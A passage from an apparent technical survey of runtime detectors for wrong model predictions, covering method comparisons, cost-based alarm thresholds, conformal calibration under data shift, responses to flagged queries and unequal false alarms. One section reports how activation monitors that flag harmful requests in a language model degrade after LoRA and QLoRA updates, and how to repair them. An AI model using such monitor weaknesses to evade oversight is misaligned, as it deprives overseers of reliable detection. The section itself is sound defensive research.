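To compare the three, the researchers counted wrong predictions as positive and used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

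TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The coefficient is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for chance-level detection. The lender's check in the earlier example, with 80% recall and 10% false alarms, has an MCC of 0.56.

| | SelfChecker | DeepInfer | Prophecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average MCC, 29 tabular networks | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
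| MCC, image network | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Time to check 10,000 images | 22.5 minutes | 29 seconds | 26 seconds |

Prophecy did poorly on images because the network made few errors on its training data, so the trees had few errors to learn from. With a balanced set of right and wrong predictions, the MCC rose to 0.50.

The ranking is doubtful, however, because the three methods don't seem to have been tested on the same errors. The next table shows how many wrong predictions the same network made, according to its description and to each method's results.

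| Network | Description | SelfChecker | DeepInfer | Prophecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank network | 202 | 538 | 648 | 232 |
| First credit network | 33 | 33 | 45 | 46 |
| Image network | 1,955 | 1,955 | 4,401 | 1,860 |

The numbers in each row should be equal. DeepInfer's MCC of 0.62 on images is based on more than twice as many errors as the network made, so it can't be compared with SelfChecker's 0.68. The safest findings are that SelfChecker works on the image network for which its designers had published code, and that DeepInfer's published accuracy is unreliable.

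DeepInfer was also faster than SelfChecker on tabular data, but only 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. DeepInfer took 2.67 seconds for 77 diabetes records and 2.63 seconds for 1,058 bank records, so nearly all of that time must have been spent starting the program. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how the two tools compare in time per query.

### Rejecting an input when the expected features are missing

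*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for a network that locates a runway's corners in images taken during an approach. The monitor rejects an image if the network hasn't found the features its answers normally depend on. The paper calls such an image out-of-model-scope, but Guérin and colleagues use that term for any input the model gets wrong.

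The network divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch by 384 numbers. Valentin and colleagues used an algorithm to find 512 recurring patterns, called atoms, and any patch's numbers can be approximately reproduced by adding up eight of them. Some atoms respond to runway edges or threshold markings, others to the colours or textures of one image source. The researchers classed an atom as "contentful" if it was active about equally often in images from four sources, and as "stylistic" otherwise. The part of the network that computes the corner positions placed 82% of its weight on contentful atoms.

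The monitor combines the atoms found in the image as a whole:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = b + Σ βⱼaⱼ, b ≤ 0 and every βⱼ ≥ 0

Here p is the estimated probability that the image is usable, and aⱼ is 1 if atom j is present and 0 if it isn't. Because b can't be positive, an image with none of the relevant atoms gets a probability of at most 0.5, and each atom found can only raise it. In training, most of the weights βⱼ shrank to zero, leaving 34 atoms, of which 78% were contentful. An engineer can see which of the 34 are missing from a rejected image.

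The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, but the task was easy. The images to reject were crops that left out all four corners of the runway, so no network could have answered correctly, and the monitor had trained on other crops of the same kind. Valentin and colleagues didn't test it on fog, blur or sensor noise, or measure whether it rejects images with large position errors. Reliance on contentful atoms doesn't guarantee accuracy. A version of the network trained from scratch placed almost the same share of its weight on them (80%), but its median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9.

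### Access and evidence

The methods need different kinds of access, and most of the evidence for them comes from undamaged inputs.

| Method | What it reads for each query | What its designers need beforehand | Inputs in the tests described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | output scores | labelled data to set T and the threshold | undamaged images; corrupted tables |
| Ensemble | several models' predictions | the other models, or data to train them | altered loan records |
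| SelfChecker | values in the chosen layers | the network, training and validation data | undamaged images and tables |
| SelfChecker++ | the same, plus a run on a generated image | the same, plus a generative network | undamaged and altered images |
| Dissector | layer values, through sub-models | the network and data to train sub-models | undamaged and altered images |
| Prophecy | neuron values | the network, with right and wrong predictions | undamaged images and tables |
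| DeepInfer | the input features | the network's weights and validation data | undamaged images and tables |
| Runway monitor | patch representations | the network, and images with and without a runway | crops without a runway |

A lender that buys predictions from another company could use only the first two, and it could use confidence only if the company supplies scores. Methods that compare layers also don't work on linear models or boosted trees, which have no hidden layers.

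Even with full access, a check may not find the evidence it needs in the network's internal values. The clerk's typed income of 5 conflicts with the tax of 15, but a network that has learned to ignore tax need not preserve that conflict in its later layers. Its internal activity on the faulty form could then look just like its activity on the form of someone who really earns $5,000. The runway monitor would have the same difficulty with such a form, because the income field contains a plausible wrong number rather than being blank.

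## How should the alarm threshold be set, and when does the check go out of date?

Suppose a detector catches 85% of victim samples and raises false alarms on 15% of correctly predicted queries. If half of the test queries are victims, as in the Picket experiments, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.85. The lender then runs it on 10,000 applications, of which 100 are victim samples and the model gets the other 9,900 right. The detector catches 85 victims and raises 1,485 false alarms. Only 5.4% of its alarms are real, and its F1 is 0.10.

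For a share π of victim samples, recall R and false-alarm rate A, Bayes' rule gives

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)A)

The same detector has a precision of 39% when one query in ten is a victim and 0.6% when one in a thousand is. If victims make up 1% of queries, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 15% to about 0.9%, with no loss of recall, for half of the alarms to be real.

### Weighing a missed error against a needless review

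Low precision can be acceptable if errors are expensive. Let p be the probability that a query is a victim sample, M the cost of letting a victim through, and r the cost of a review. Letting the query through costs pM on average. Reviewing it costs r, whatever the reviewer finds. The check should therefore flag the query if pM > r, or

p > r/M

If only needless reviews have a cost, the comparison is between pM and (1 − p)r, and the threshold becomes r/(M + r). The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, mixes up the two versions. Its credit example assigns a cost of 1 to labelling a good borrower "bad", 5 to labelling a bad borrower "good", and 0 to correct labels. It gives the threshold as 1/5, but the break-even point with those costs is 1/6.

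Suppose a review costs $15 and always corrects the error. A wrong decision costs the lender $600, so its threshold is 15/600, or 2.5%. A shop that offers small instalment plans loses $100 on a wrong decision, so its threshold is 15%. The table compares two settings of one detector on 10,000 queries with 100 victims. The loose setting is the one above. The strict setting has a recall of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

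| Setting | Flagged | Victims caught | Net saving, lender | Net saving, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1,570 | 85 | $27,450 | −$15,050 |
| Strict | 139 | 40 | $21,915 | $1,915 |

Moving from strict to loose adds 1,431 reviews and catches 45 more victims, so 3.1% of the extra alarms catch a victim. That is above the lender's threshold and far below the shop's. If reviewers corrected only some of the victims they saw, both thresholds would have to rise.

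Chow's rule, a standard result for classifiers that may decline to answer, applies the same reasoning to all wrong predictions. If declining is c times as bad as an error, the model should answer only when its chosen class has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2, it matters only whether the probability exceeds 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. A score therefore needs to be accurate only near the threshold. But *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns against using the rule when the probabilities are only estimates from data.

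Picket's p is an estimate of that kind, learned from training data in which half the examples are victims. In the earlier example, the detector gave the clerk's slip a p of 0.92, or odds of about 11.5 to 1. If only 1% of live queries are victims, the odds shrink by a factor of 99, and the probability falls to about 10%. The lender should still flag the query, but the shop should let it through. This correction works only if p was accurate on the balanced data and live corruption resembles the artificial kind.

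### Thresholds for unforeseen threats

Operators can compare thresholds only on labelled examples, which may not include the corruption that arrives later. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with 24 monitors, built from three image collections, two network architectures and four scoring methods. Each monitor had to reject the network's wrong predictions and accept the right ones. Each test mixed ordinary images with one of nine threats, which were unfamiliar objects, altered images or deliberate attacks, the same kinds that Guérin and colleagues used.

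The researchers chose each threshold on separate data, which they put together in four ways:

- ordinary images only;
- ordinary images and examples of the threat in the test;
- ordinary images and the other eight threats;
- ordinary images and all nine threats.

Picking the threshold with the best F1 led the monitor to reject every test image in 116 of 864 experiments. The study then tried two alternatives. The first repeated examples of whichever was rarer, right or wrong predictions, until the two were roughly balanced, and then used F1. The second used the g-mean, √(R(1 − A)), which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

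Thresholds chosen with examples of the actual threat worked best. Adding the other eight threats to those examples made the results worse. When the actual threat was unknown, setting the threshold with the g-mean on ordinary images alone worked best. In the tests, this gave better g-means than setting it with balanced F1 on the eight-threat mixture, and about the same F1.

These conclusions come from rankings, which don't show how large the differences were. Dang and colleagues give figures for one case, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 under the FGSM attack. They selected it because its results varied a lot with the choice of data, so it is an extreme example.

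| Data for choosing the threshold | Criterion | Errors caught | Right predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | balanced F1 | 97% | 45% |
| Ordinary images and FGSM | balanced F1 | 91% | 32% |
| Ordinary images and eight other threats | balanced F1 | 94% | 35% |
| Ordinary images | g-mean | 91% | 32% |
| Ordinary images and FGSM | g-mean | 88% | 29% |
| Ordinary images and eight other threats | g-mean | 61% | 16% |

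The monitor's scores are the same in every row, with an AUROC of 0.848, but the share of errors caught varies from 61% to 97%. The eight other threats range from invisible attacks to images of unknown objects, so they spread the scores widely and move the threshold away from a suitable value for FGSM.

Using a mixture of noise types did less harm in training Picket's detectors than in setting a threshold, as the earlier results with known noise suggested. Liu and colleagues compared training on the mixture with training on the exact test noise, using logistic regression as the downstream model. The exact noise raised F1 from 0.820 to 0.865 for deliberate changes on Wine, but the mixture did as well or slightly better on Adult and Marketing. A trained detector can learn different patterns for different kinds of noise, which a single threshold cannot do.

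The threshold can also vary by chance. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes two detectors, Argus and Euler, that set their thresholds at a percentile of the scores from a random sample of training events. A different random seed gives a different sample and threshold, which can substantially change which attacks the detectors catch. AUROC doesn't measure this variation because it isn't calculated at a particular threshold.

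### What conformal calibration can guarantee

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold that limits the false-alarm rate. The operator collects n correctly predicted queries that played no part in training the detector, and compares the score s of each new query with theirs:

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

The check flags the query if this value is at most α. With 999 calibration queries and α = 0.05, it flags a query if no more than 49 of them scored at least as high as the query. If new correctly predicted queries come from the same source as the calibration queries, a new one is equally likely to take any place among the 1,000 scores, so it lands in the top 50 and is flagged only 5% of the time. This guarantee holds even for a useless score, because it covers false alarms and not recall. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty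 Quantification* (2021) accordingly states it for clean data only.

The 5% limit on the false-alarm rate applies to the average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, use a known formula for how the rate varies from set to set. By this formula, 95% of sets with 999 queries give a rate between about 3.7% and 6.4%. With only 99 queries, the range is about 1.7% to 10%. They checked the formula on 53 separate sets of 10,000 images of house numbers, and the rates varied as predicted. A stricter threshold can keep the rate for the set in use below the limit with a chosen confidence, such as 90%.

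The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the source of the queries stays the same. Suppose the lender calibrates on clean forms, then a new branch sends in many forms with small slips that the model tolerates. The predictions are right, but the forms look more suspicious than the calibration forms, so the false-alarm rate can exceed 5%. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives an upper limit of α + ε on this rate, where ε is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the old and new distributions. With α = 5% and ε = 10%, up to 15% of these queries could raise false alarms. Monitoring the data can warn the operator of such a shift, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

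New noise can also produce victim samples with low suspicion scores. Recall then falls sharply, even though the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. Guaranteeing recall requires examples of failures in the calibration data, and the guarantee holds only for failures of the same kind.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, calibrated a detector of robot failures to meet targets for both its false-alarm rate and its recall. The detector uses the internal values of the models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The calibration procedure either finds a threshold that meets both targets with 90% confidence or returns none. It returned none in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the targets. In the other runs, both targets held on new attempts at familiar tasks. On unfamiliar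 tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of those runs and the recall target in 57% to 90%.

A simpler conformal method, which always gives a threshold, met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. The comparison is biased towards the joint method because it leaves out the runs where that method gave no threshold. The percentages are also rough because there were so few runs.

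Conformal calibration is also commonly used to produce a set of possible labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability. Coverage is the share of sets that do contain it. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) calibrated a classifier on clean ImageNet photographs and tested it on corrupted ones. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Corruption (severity out of 5) | Coverage | Empty sets | Coverage among non-empty sets |
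|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (3) | 84% | 6% | 90% |
| Brightness (5) | 75% | 10% | 83% |
| Contrast (3) | 60% | 17% | 72% |
| Contrast (5) | 5% | 76% | 22% |
| Defocus blur (3) | 50% | 27% | 68% |
| Defocus blur (5) | 23% | 50% | 46% |

An operator could treat an empty set as an alarm. Under severe contrast changes, this would flag about three quarters of the images, but most of the remaining sets would still not contain the correct label.

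Results on tabular data are similar. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) studied models that predict kidney disease. Against a target of 90%, coverage was between 80% and 98% on data like the calibration data, but fell to between 21% and 25% on records from a different source.

*Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) summarises two remedies. One gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data, which requires an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become. The other adjusts the threshold continually as outcomes arrive. The lender would struggle to do this, because it learns the outcomes late or never. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) explains that errors in the outcomes can also severely weaken the guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal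 Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends collecting a new calibration set whenever the inputs or the mix of labels shifts.

### What to do with a flagged query

The consequences of an alarm depend on what the operator does next. The simplest response is to withhold the prediction. This may be enough for a suspected attack, but it doesn't help a loan applicant whose income a clerk mistyped. Without a decision, the applicant gets no loan, just as if the application had been wrongly refused.

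A person can check the form against the payslip, which the program can't do. But at a precision of 5.4%, reviewers see about 17 good applications for every victim, and they may stop checking carefully, much as Meta's engineers silenced their alerting tool. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) analyses a form of abstention in which the decision-maker must decide without seeing the model's prediction, but the lender's reviewer would be better off seeing which entry fits badly with the rest.

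The program can also repair the input and predict again. InputReflector, the tool in *Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production* (2021), replaces a suspicious image with a similar one from the training data. It recognised problematic images with 77% average accuracy and raised the network's average accuracy on ordinary and altered images by about 35%.

Repairing a form is riskier than flagging it. If the clerk mistyped the income as 5, replacing it with PicketNet's prediction of $60,000 leads to the right approval. But if the income was right and the tax of 15 was the mistake, the same repair leads to approval of a $150,000 loan for someone who earns $5,000. The predicted value is safer as a suggestion to the reviewer.

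The last option is a simpler fallback, such as a rule that uses only tax when the income looks wrong. The fallback will usually be less accurate on clean forms, and the operator may need it often. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a system that falls back on standard care when it can't show that another choice is safe enough. As the data became noisier, safety violations stayed within the limit, but the system used standard care more often.

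Different errors may need different responses. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector also predicts the type of failure, so that an operator can choose whether to stop the robot, try again or hand over to a person. They showed corrections working in a few examples but didn't measure how often corrections work.

### When the downstream model changes

Suppose the lender changes its rule to lower the loan limit from four times income to three. The minimum income needed for a $150,000 loan rises from $37,500 to $50,000. A slip that turns $60,000 into $45,000 was harmless under the old rule but causes a refusal under the new one. The old detector was trained to treat such slips as harmless, so it may not flag this one. If the lender loosened the rule instead, the detector would flag slips that no longer matter.

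Retraining can also change how a network represents the same input, which can make checks that read its internal values unreliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested simple classifiers that read a language model's internal values to flag, for example, harmful requests or personal data. Duan trained the classifiers on two models, then updated the models in up to twelve ways without changing the classifiers. The updates included quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory; LoRA, which adapts a model to new data by training a small set of extra weights; and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

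| Update | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | 1% to 3% of cases | none |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

The damage also varied by task. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for classifiers that detect personal data, but in only 8% for those that distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Even when AUROC fell only slightly, recall at a strict threshold could fall more. For classifiers that recognise high-stakes situations, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but recall at a false-alarm rate of 1% dropped by about 12 percentage points.

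Duan found a repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same inputs through the old and new models, fits a map from the new internal values back to the old ones, and applies the old classifier to the mapped values. By a lenient standard, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. A case counted as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70.

The repair wouldn't be enough for a victim-sample detector, because its correct labels change with the model. Duan's classifiers keep the same correct labels, since a harmful request is still harmful after the language model changes. For a victim-sample detector, the lender has to label the corrupted records again. It can then measure recall and false alarms at the old threshold, refit the detector if necessary, and recalibrate on queries that the new model gets right.

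These results measure decay per update, not per month, so they don't show how long a check stays valid. Liu and colleagues didn't test Picket's detectors after retraining the downstream model, so how quickly those detectors decay is unknown. At a company that retrains its models as often as Meta does, revalidation would have to be automatic. It can take little computing time. The robot-failure detector took 6.8 seconds to train and less than 2 milliseconds to calibrate for each pair of targets.

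### Unequal false alarms

An overall false-alarm rate of 5% can hide large differences between groups. If a tenth of applicants are self-employed, the rate could be 14% for them and 4% for everyone else. Large deductions could cause such a difference, because they can make a self-employed applicant's accurate form look inconsistent.

Most of the evidence from models in use concerns confidence checks. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that withholding the least confident predictions generally raises average accuracy on the rest, but can widen the accuracy gaps between groups. It can still work well if the model was equally accurate for all groups before any predictions were withheld. *Unequal Uncertainty* reports that a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so their cases more often go to a person who has no prediction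 to consult.

A check that flags every blank field would probably also flag some groups more than others. In the Adult data, which Liu and colleagues used, the missing values are in occupation, type of employer and native country. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) describes these fields as apparently strongly related to protected attributes such as race and sex.

The evidence for Picket comes from filtering training data, not from live queries. Liu and colleagues compared the shares of clean rows that Picket kept in majority and minority groups. The shares differed by less than 5 percentage points for most attributes, but by much more for marital status and language in the Marketing data. Liu and colleagues didn't report false-alarm rates by group for the victim-sample detectors.

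The lender can measure false alarms separately for each group and, if necessary, calibrate a separate threshold for each. But a rare group has few calibration queries. With only 99 of them, a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate could easily produce a rate anywhere from 2% to 10%.
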